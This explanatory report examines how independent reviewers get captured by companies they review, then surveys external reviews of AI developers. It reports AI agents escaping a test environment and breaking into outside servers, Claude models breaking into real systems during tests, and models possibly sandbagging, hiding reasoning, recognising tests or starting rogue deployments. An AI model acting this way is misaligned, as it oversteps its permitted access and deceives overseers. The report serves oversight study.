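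Reviewers can also divide the work. In the fictional developer's case, many university researchers could check whether the network contains a hidden feedback connection, because they have studied the code of published Transformers. It might take someone who has trained a similar model to judge whether an unusual training method taught this one to leave things out of its written reasoning. That person could come from a rival developer, though a rival might benefit from a harsh verdict or from what it learned about the method. A former employee who had sold all their shares could explain the training records, while reviewers with no ties to the company chose what to examine and wrote the conclusions.

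## How reviewers come to serve the companies they review

A reviewer may be independent when it signs a contract, but its judgement can come to serve the party under review as the work goes on. Economists call this *capture*. George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and are its main beneficiaries. He was writing about government agencies, but a private certifier or a non-profit that tests AI models can also be captured, even if nobody pays a bribe.

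A favourable verdict can have causes other than capture. The reviewer may honestly agree with the company because the product is safe. It may also miss faults through lack of skill or time, but then it should miss about as many at companies it has no ties to. Or the company may have deceived a reviewer who was trying to find the truth, for example by hiding documents.

Capture differs from these other explanations because the reviewer's conclusion depends on their interests, even when the evidence stays the same. For example, a reviewer paid by the fictional AI developer might accept the claim that the model's written reasoning reveals its plans. If the same person with the same files would have rejected the claim on a government salary, the developer has captured the reviewer. Nobody can rerun a single review this way, but economists ran a similar test with several hundred factories in India.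 In practice the explanations can combine, since a reviewer who wants to keep a client may ask fewer questions and so be easier to deceive.

### Routes to capture

The most obvious influence on reviewers is payment by the company, and it is stronger when the company can also choose its reviewer. Over time, companies' choices can also affect which reviewers stay in business. Suppose strict and lenient firms each start with half the clients and never change their standards, but every year half of the strict firms' remaining clients move to lenient ones. After three years, the lenient firms do 94% of the reviews.

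A reviewer may also hope to work for the company later. In a 2018 study of American patent examiners, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The second result makes it less likely that firms were simply hiring examiners who already admired their work.

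Under *delegation*, a regulator lets the company's own employees do part of the reviewing. These employees know the product well, but their employer sets their pay and can end their careers. Even reviewers who take no money depend on the developer for access, because they need it to invite them back.

A company's influence is hardest to detect when reviewers come to see the problem as the company does. The law professor James Kwak called this *cultural capture*, and suggested that regulators absorb an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire their status or know them socially. A reviewer captured in this way is sincere, but after years among AI developers might never question whether a model should exist, only whether its filters work. However, people who understand a technology often agree about it for good reasons, so a shared outlook is weak evidence of capture by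 itself.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the new model handle like older 737s and designed it to rely on a single sensor.

Boeing employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the FAA. Boeing paid these *authorised representatives*, but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that each part met the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

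The FAA's information about MCAS was out of date by then. Boeing had told the agency that the software could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but did not submit certification documents describing the change. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked those officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

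In September 2020, the Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its *Final Committee Report*, which describes a simulator test from 2012. A Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. *Business Jet Traveler* reported that in 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and faulty sensors, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

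Pressure to compete with Airbus' A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

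Several failures overlapped in this case. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The gap between the FAA's flight-test staff and its certification engineers looks more like poor organisation than capture. The authorised representatives' silence is much better evidence of capture, because they had relevant information and a duty to the FAA, but were paid by the company that benefited from their silence. The FAA's managers may have been captured too. Plane and Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that they sometimes overruled their own technical experts, though managers can also do that for honest reasons.

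In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers, made interference with their work punishable, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including changes to software like MCAS. Congress kept delegation because the FAA lacked the staff and expertise to do all the work itself. Boeing reorganised its representatives so that ordinary managers had less power over them, but in February 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress found that the new structure still allowed retaliation, particularly through salaries and layoff decisions. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in September 2025 it began sharing that job with Boeing again.

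### The PIP implants

The French company PIP (Poly Implant Prothèse) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone from 2001 and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. The German company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body. Its auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, giving about ten days' notice each time. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before audits, which the notice made easy. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

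Patients sued TÜV Rheinland, which argued that PIP had deceived it too. In a German patient's case, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to do more only once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The patient lost. In France, one court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, the country's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found negligence in 2021.

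The PIP case is mainly an example of a company deceiving its reviewer. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland fees, but nobody has shown that they affected the certifier's judgement. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, as did other certifiers of the period. Whether it was negligent is a separate question. An auditor who compared PIP's purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants it sold might have noticed that PIP was buying far too little. PIP could have forged those records as well, but it would have needed help from its supplier or a second set of accounts.

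### Fake devices

Journalists have tested certifiers more directly. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an artificial hip that did not exist. They based the file on a recalled metal hip, and the data showed that the device could release dangerous amounts of metal into the body. A notified body in Slovakia accepted the design. A representative of another certifier assured the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. Two years later the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten presented a mandarin orange net as a mesh for supporting women's pelvic organs, and three notified bodies indicated that they would probably be willing to certify it.

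The reporters lied about who they were, but that doesn't excuse the Slovak certifier for missing the hip's main danger, which was in the file. Either its staff did not understand the data or they did not want to lose a customer. At the other certifier, the salesperson's remark about being on the manufacturers' side is evidence of capture, but it is weak evidence of how the engineers worked. To measure the effect of the fee, the reporters would have had to send the same file to reviewers who gained nothing by approving it.

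### The Gujarat experiment

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan made that kind of comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. The law required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

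With the regulator's agreement, the economists randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for 2009 and 2010. The 240 in the control group kept the usual system. For the other 233, several things changed at once:

- the economists assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, well above what factories usually paid;
- engineers from independent technical colleges returned to a random fifth of the sites, usually within a few days, and repeated the measurements;
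- in the second year, auditors whose reports had been more accurate received higher pay.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Repeated measurements put the true figure at 59%. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, a pattern that careless measurement would be unlikely to produce. Auditors who took no measurements could have reported any number, and they chose ones that would please the client.

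Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly about the factories under the new rules. This largely rules out incompetence as the explanation, since an auditor's skill does not change from one factory to the next. Factories in both groups could have deceived auditors by cleaning up for the visit, so this is unlikely to explain the difference.

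The factories in the new system also polluted less. A survey team measured pollution after the experiment and found that these factories' average was 0.21 standard deviations lower, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator once it received honest reports.

Because the economists assigned factories at random, the comparison can isolate the effect of the whole package. It can't separate the effects of randomly assigned auditors, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks, because every factory in the new system got all four. The extra pay for accuracy came a year later, but comparing the years gives only weak evidence of its effect because auditors were also gaining experience with the new rules. Testing every combination of just three components would have required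 eight groups of about 59 factories, with the regulator running eight systems at once.

For AI reviews, the experiment is strong evidence that reviewers' incentives can change their findings, but weaker evidence for any single reform, such as a pooled fund without re-checks. Smoke is also much easier to re-check than a safety case, because two engineers with working instruments should get similar readings from a chimney, while two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI model would deceive its users.

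### METR's account of its own judgement

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a review of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledges in the report that it relies on strong working relationships with these companies, and that this reliance affected the design of the review and smaller decisions during it.

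The main example is the *silent exit*. A company could withdraw for any reason, without METR telling anyone, until it had approved the use of its confidential information in the report. METR presents this as a concession to its relationships with the companies. It meant that a company afraid of public embarrassment could join at little risk, which probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for a trial unlike anything they had done before. But a company that disliked what METR was finding could also have left without readers knowing.

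METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting when companies wanted to remove information. It told readers about a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were cut without a note. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

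Any careful reviewer would make some of these decisions, since a claim that a reviewer can't defend should usually stay out of a report, whether or not it flatters the company. But METR describes extra caution only about claims that companies would dislike, which is worrying. If a reviewer drops every doubtful criticism but keeps equally doubtful praise, the report will be too favourable even when each sentence in it is true.

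METR stands by its conclusions, and there are good reasons to take that seriously. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. A reviewer that fully served the companies would also be unlikely to publish this list of influences. Still, METR can disclose only the influences it noticed. Its account is best read as evidence that dependence on access put pressure on peripheral parts of the review, not that the companies determined its conclusions. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

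### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers inside a company depend on its employees as well as its executives, since employees know which documents exist and which questions to ask. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of that incident, and Balesni had also worked on it.

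OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR.

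Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, gives a more specific account. OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September news article said the company's new Astra model used a design that made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through self-deleting messages.

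The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They deny leaking the story about Astra and say it damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They write that Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. They say that she asked the IT department to remove her access, that the department failed to do so, and that when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

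Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked the company to promise not to fire employees who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

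The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and disappearing messages make it harder to find out what someone shared. But people also use such messages for ordinary privacy, and OpenAI has not published the policies it says the three broke or any example of a secret they revealed. The surviving messages, and OpenAI's treatment of other staff who spoke to outsiders in similar ways, would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

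The effect on reviewers may be the same whoever is right. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, many will say less, and the evaluator will have to rely more on what the company chooses to present. The dispute here concerned a design that hides a model's reasoning, which is close to the hidden connection in the running example. An employee might be the only person who would tell a reviewer that such a connection exists. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would protect its secrets as well as its critics.

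### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Route it weakens most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Choice of reviewer | Some reviewers will lack the skills for the system they are given |
| Pooled fees | Payment | Someone has to run the fund, and companies may try to influence it |
| Rotation | Social ties and shared views | Each new reviewer has to learn the system from the beginning |
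| Re-checks | Any route that changes the findings | A second team needs pay and access to the same secrets |
| Liability | Payment, and carelessness | Insurance is expensive, and small reviewers may leave |

Random assignment works best when there are many competent reviewers. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them by lottery, but only a few groups can analyse the most advanced AI models. A lottery could still choose among those groups but, like a pooled fund, it would leave the developer in control of access.

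Financial auditing already uses rotation. In the United States, the partner in charge of a large company's audit must change every five years, and the European Union generally requires large companies to change audit firms after ten. AI developers replace their models much more often, so a ten-year limit would have little effect, while a one-year limit would waste much of what each reviewer had learned. Replacing some members of the review team each year would bring in new people while keeping more of that knowledge.

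Re-checks deter false approvals only if the penalties are large enough. Suppose a false approval would earn a reviewer £100,000 in future contracts, and a second team re-checks one review in five and always finds the error. The reviewer would expect to lose money by cheating only if the penalty exceeded £500,000. If the second team found only half of the errors, the penalty would have to exceed £1 million. Re-checks are most reliable for narrow factual questions. A second engineer could probably repeat the search for the fictional developer's hidden connection within days. Re-checking the whole safety case would take far longer, and a different conclusion might be an honest disagreement.

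Liability gives victims compensation and reviewers a reason to be careful, but the French litigation over PIP took most of a decade. The threat of damages might also lead reviewers to write reports too guarded to rely on. A global certifier can insure against lawsuits far more easily than a non-profit with a few dozen staff, so strict liability could leave the work to large firms that also sell other services to developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for reviewers who act in good faith and follow established good practice. This would keep careless reviewers liable without punishing every honest mistake.

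One proposal is an "auditor of auditors" that could re-check samples of AI reviews and withdraw a reviewer's accreditation. It is modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect American accounting firms. The new body would also need protection from capture. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because it had obtained secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from a board employee who was hoping for a job at KPMG.

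## What reviewers of AI developers were shown and what they found

In 2025 and 2026, several leading AI developers showed outside reviewers some of their confidential material and let them publish their conclusions. METR did most of these reviews. Its reviews show what access developers granted and, in some cases, whether that access changed the reviewers' minds.

The reviews took three forms. In a *model test*, reviewers give a system tasks and measure what it does. In a *review of a safety argument*, the developer writes out its reasons for thinking a system is safe, and reviewers look for weak steps and missing evidence. In an *embedded assessment*, reviewers work inside the developer and reach their own conclusion. In the case of the fictional AI developer, a tester would measure how much the model can work out without writing anything down. Someone reviewing the safety argument would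 ask how the developer knows that the network has no hidden feedback connection, and an embedded reviewer could ask to see the code.

### Model tests

Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model and some of its own test results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), groups working on biological and cyber risks tested the model with and without its safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's raw chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

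The testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI had to approve anything they wanted to publish. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and payment never depended on the result. Under contract terms that OpenAI published, whatever a tester discovers by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information. A tester who found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI kept for internal use would therefore need written permission to publish the finding.

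Anyone can test a model without permission if its weights are free to download. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, but worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test theirs. METR can also test any commercial model once customers can use it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested such models on skills that matter in AI research and found that those skills were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

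Tests of public models can't cover the stronger ones that developers use internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to look beyond these tests. Testers usually receive the final version of a model shortly before its release, but the behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which tests of the model alone can't measure. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in concluding that such evaluators are necessary, but the timing of the incident supports that conclusion.

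### Anthropic's sabotage reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a safety argument about *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help to cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It examined nine ways in which a model might do such damage and made three general claims about Opus 4:

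- it was unreliable at long, complex tasks;
- it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks;
- it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, and samples from its tests of the model's behaviour. METR also saw the evidence behind an earlier ruling that the model stayed below Anthropic's threshold for dangerous autonomy. It interviewed key employees and had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions that the verdict would depend on. Its follow-up questions included how accurate Anthropic's monitoring software was, whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published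 the checklist but could not publish the answers.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor problems and 6 significant ones. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic had improved its report.

One remaining disagreement concerned the claim about hidden reasoning, which closely resembles the fictional developer's premise P1, that the reasoning that matters appears in the text. METR mostly accepted the claim for complex tasks, but not for simple thoughts, such as a guess that a test is under way, because a model might not need to write those down. It concluded that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" harmful reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, but thought this unlikely given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

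METR also objected to arguments that depended on undisclosed training. Anthropic had written that Opus 4 would have had difficulty underperforming on purpose because Anthropic had trained it hard for reliable performance. METR replied that Anthropic had not described this training. If it consisted mostly of short tasks, it would provide little evidence about whether the model could deliberately underperform on long ones.

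Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the redactions, which were fairly small. They covered details of how Anthropic filtered its data and trained its models, how its models differed from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. METR judged that they struck a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and transparency. It considered only two material to its assessment: an estimate of how much more *effective compute* had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.) On METR's advice, Anthropic said publicly that it had shared this information but did not reveal it.

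Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, made a similar claim. METR received an unredacted version dated 11 February 2026 and a revised one dated 3 March, and published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on 12 March. METR's main objection was that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might not be sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they might have missed similar cases that nobody had yet noticed.

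METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was available to anyone, and it came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

The report contained five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR (2026) found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also found that Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as public safety for the fifth. In METR's view, publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

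### A conclusion without adequate support

In its most critical review, in May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had argued this in a risk report dated February, and part of its evidence was a survey of its own staff who used the model.

METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research. A model that greatly speeds up human researchers could contribute to the danger long before it replaces them.

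METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated such a field.

METR wrote a second review to cover changes Anthropic had prepared to the report. In it, METR noted that the argument relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

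### Two reviews of the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mainly covered its Mythos 5 model and the unreleased Model 2. The part on misalignment made eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that known misbehaviour would probably do little harm. Anthropic listed several ways it might be wrong, one being that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

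*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in the reasoning, but they have to trust the measurements. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

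METR knew far more when it reviewed the section on automated research, because it did so during its embedded assessment. It had a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

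The private version helps explain the disagreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

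### OpenAI's request for criticism of a method

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of language models with downloadable weights, OpenAI retrained the models to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cyberattacks. It did this because anyone could retrain them for harmful purposes after the release, and OpenAI could not take them back. It concluded that the retrained models still did not reach the level of ability that its safety framework calls High.

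OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat this work, because few organisations besides the major developers had the equipment and skills. OpenAI says that over several weeks it gave the reviewers records of the test runs and details of the retraining, and collected their recommendations. It changed the final retraining process as a result. It also published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, with its reasons for rejecting the others. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own summary that October.

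The reviewers could improve the experiment before it was final, which is hard to do with a finished safety argument. But they depended on OpenAI to carry it out properly. That dependence matters less for gpt-oss than it would for a secret model, since any group with enough computing power can now download the weights and try the experiment itself.

### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It concerned what each company was doing with AI, rather than a single model before release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also answered questions about how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving.

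METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could disclose in the public report, but could not veto the report itself.

METR wanted to know whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- means: what harmful actions the agents could carry out;
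- motive: whether they might attempt them;
- opportunity: whether the attempts could succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to stop it. METR expected this limitation to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

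Some of the evidence about safeguards came from a separate project. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and METR reports that he or she found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider who had the finished model but could not see the company's internal systems could not have found them.

METR said that, except where noted, it knew of no other redacted information that was important to its conclusions. But those conclusions covered the four companies together, so an insurer deciding whether to cover one company could not tell whether that company's safeguards were better or worse than the others'.

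### METR's assessment at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an embedded assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic's public claim was that the speed-up was significant but less than twofold. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

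*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered. The list included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in different areas of training, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. Brinsa adds that METR learned when each internal model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

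The access exceeded METR's expectations, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance, although it had used internal models at four companies earlier in the year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the lack of unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems among the assessment's main limitations. Anthropic had promised to give embedded evaluators access like that of its employees, but METR's access for this assessment was narrower.

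#### The estimate

The main measurement was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR's central estimate was that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it previously made in about 23 months.

The interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how the test questions' difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

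Including models from other developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, which could make the comparison misleading.

METR also considered evidence that it could not publish. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. AP (2026) omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

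METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models about twice as fast as before with AI's help and about 1.2 times as fast without it. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. An employee who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run them, so faster individual work may not speed up model improvement by the same amount.

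#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

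Mowshowitz points out that the missing material includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR found no clear bottlenecks, which is among the most alarming findings in the assessment, and outsiders can't check it. According to Brinsa, they also can't see some of the evidence METR used to decide how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR had endorsed redactions in 2025 but did not endorse these. It wrote that they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

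Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence is stronger here than in most reviews, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could make matters worse if that research is already moving dangerously fast. But this doesn't justify withholding the same evidence from a second reviewer who accepts the same confidentiality terms. A second opinion would be useful because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them.

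#### An incident found by preparing files

Sharing records with METR also exposed a problem unrelated to the speed of research. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

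The search missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing a complete set of records for an outside reviewer was enough to reveal the incident, without METR having to detect anything.

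### OpenAI's pilot assessments

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules, including on-site work in a secure environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

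| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | Use the model's internal activity to monitor and debug training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
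| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including cases its tests and monitors missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI has not released |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

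Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and to raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many old transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

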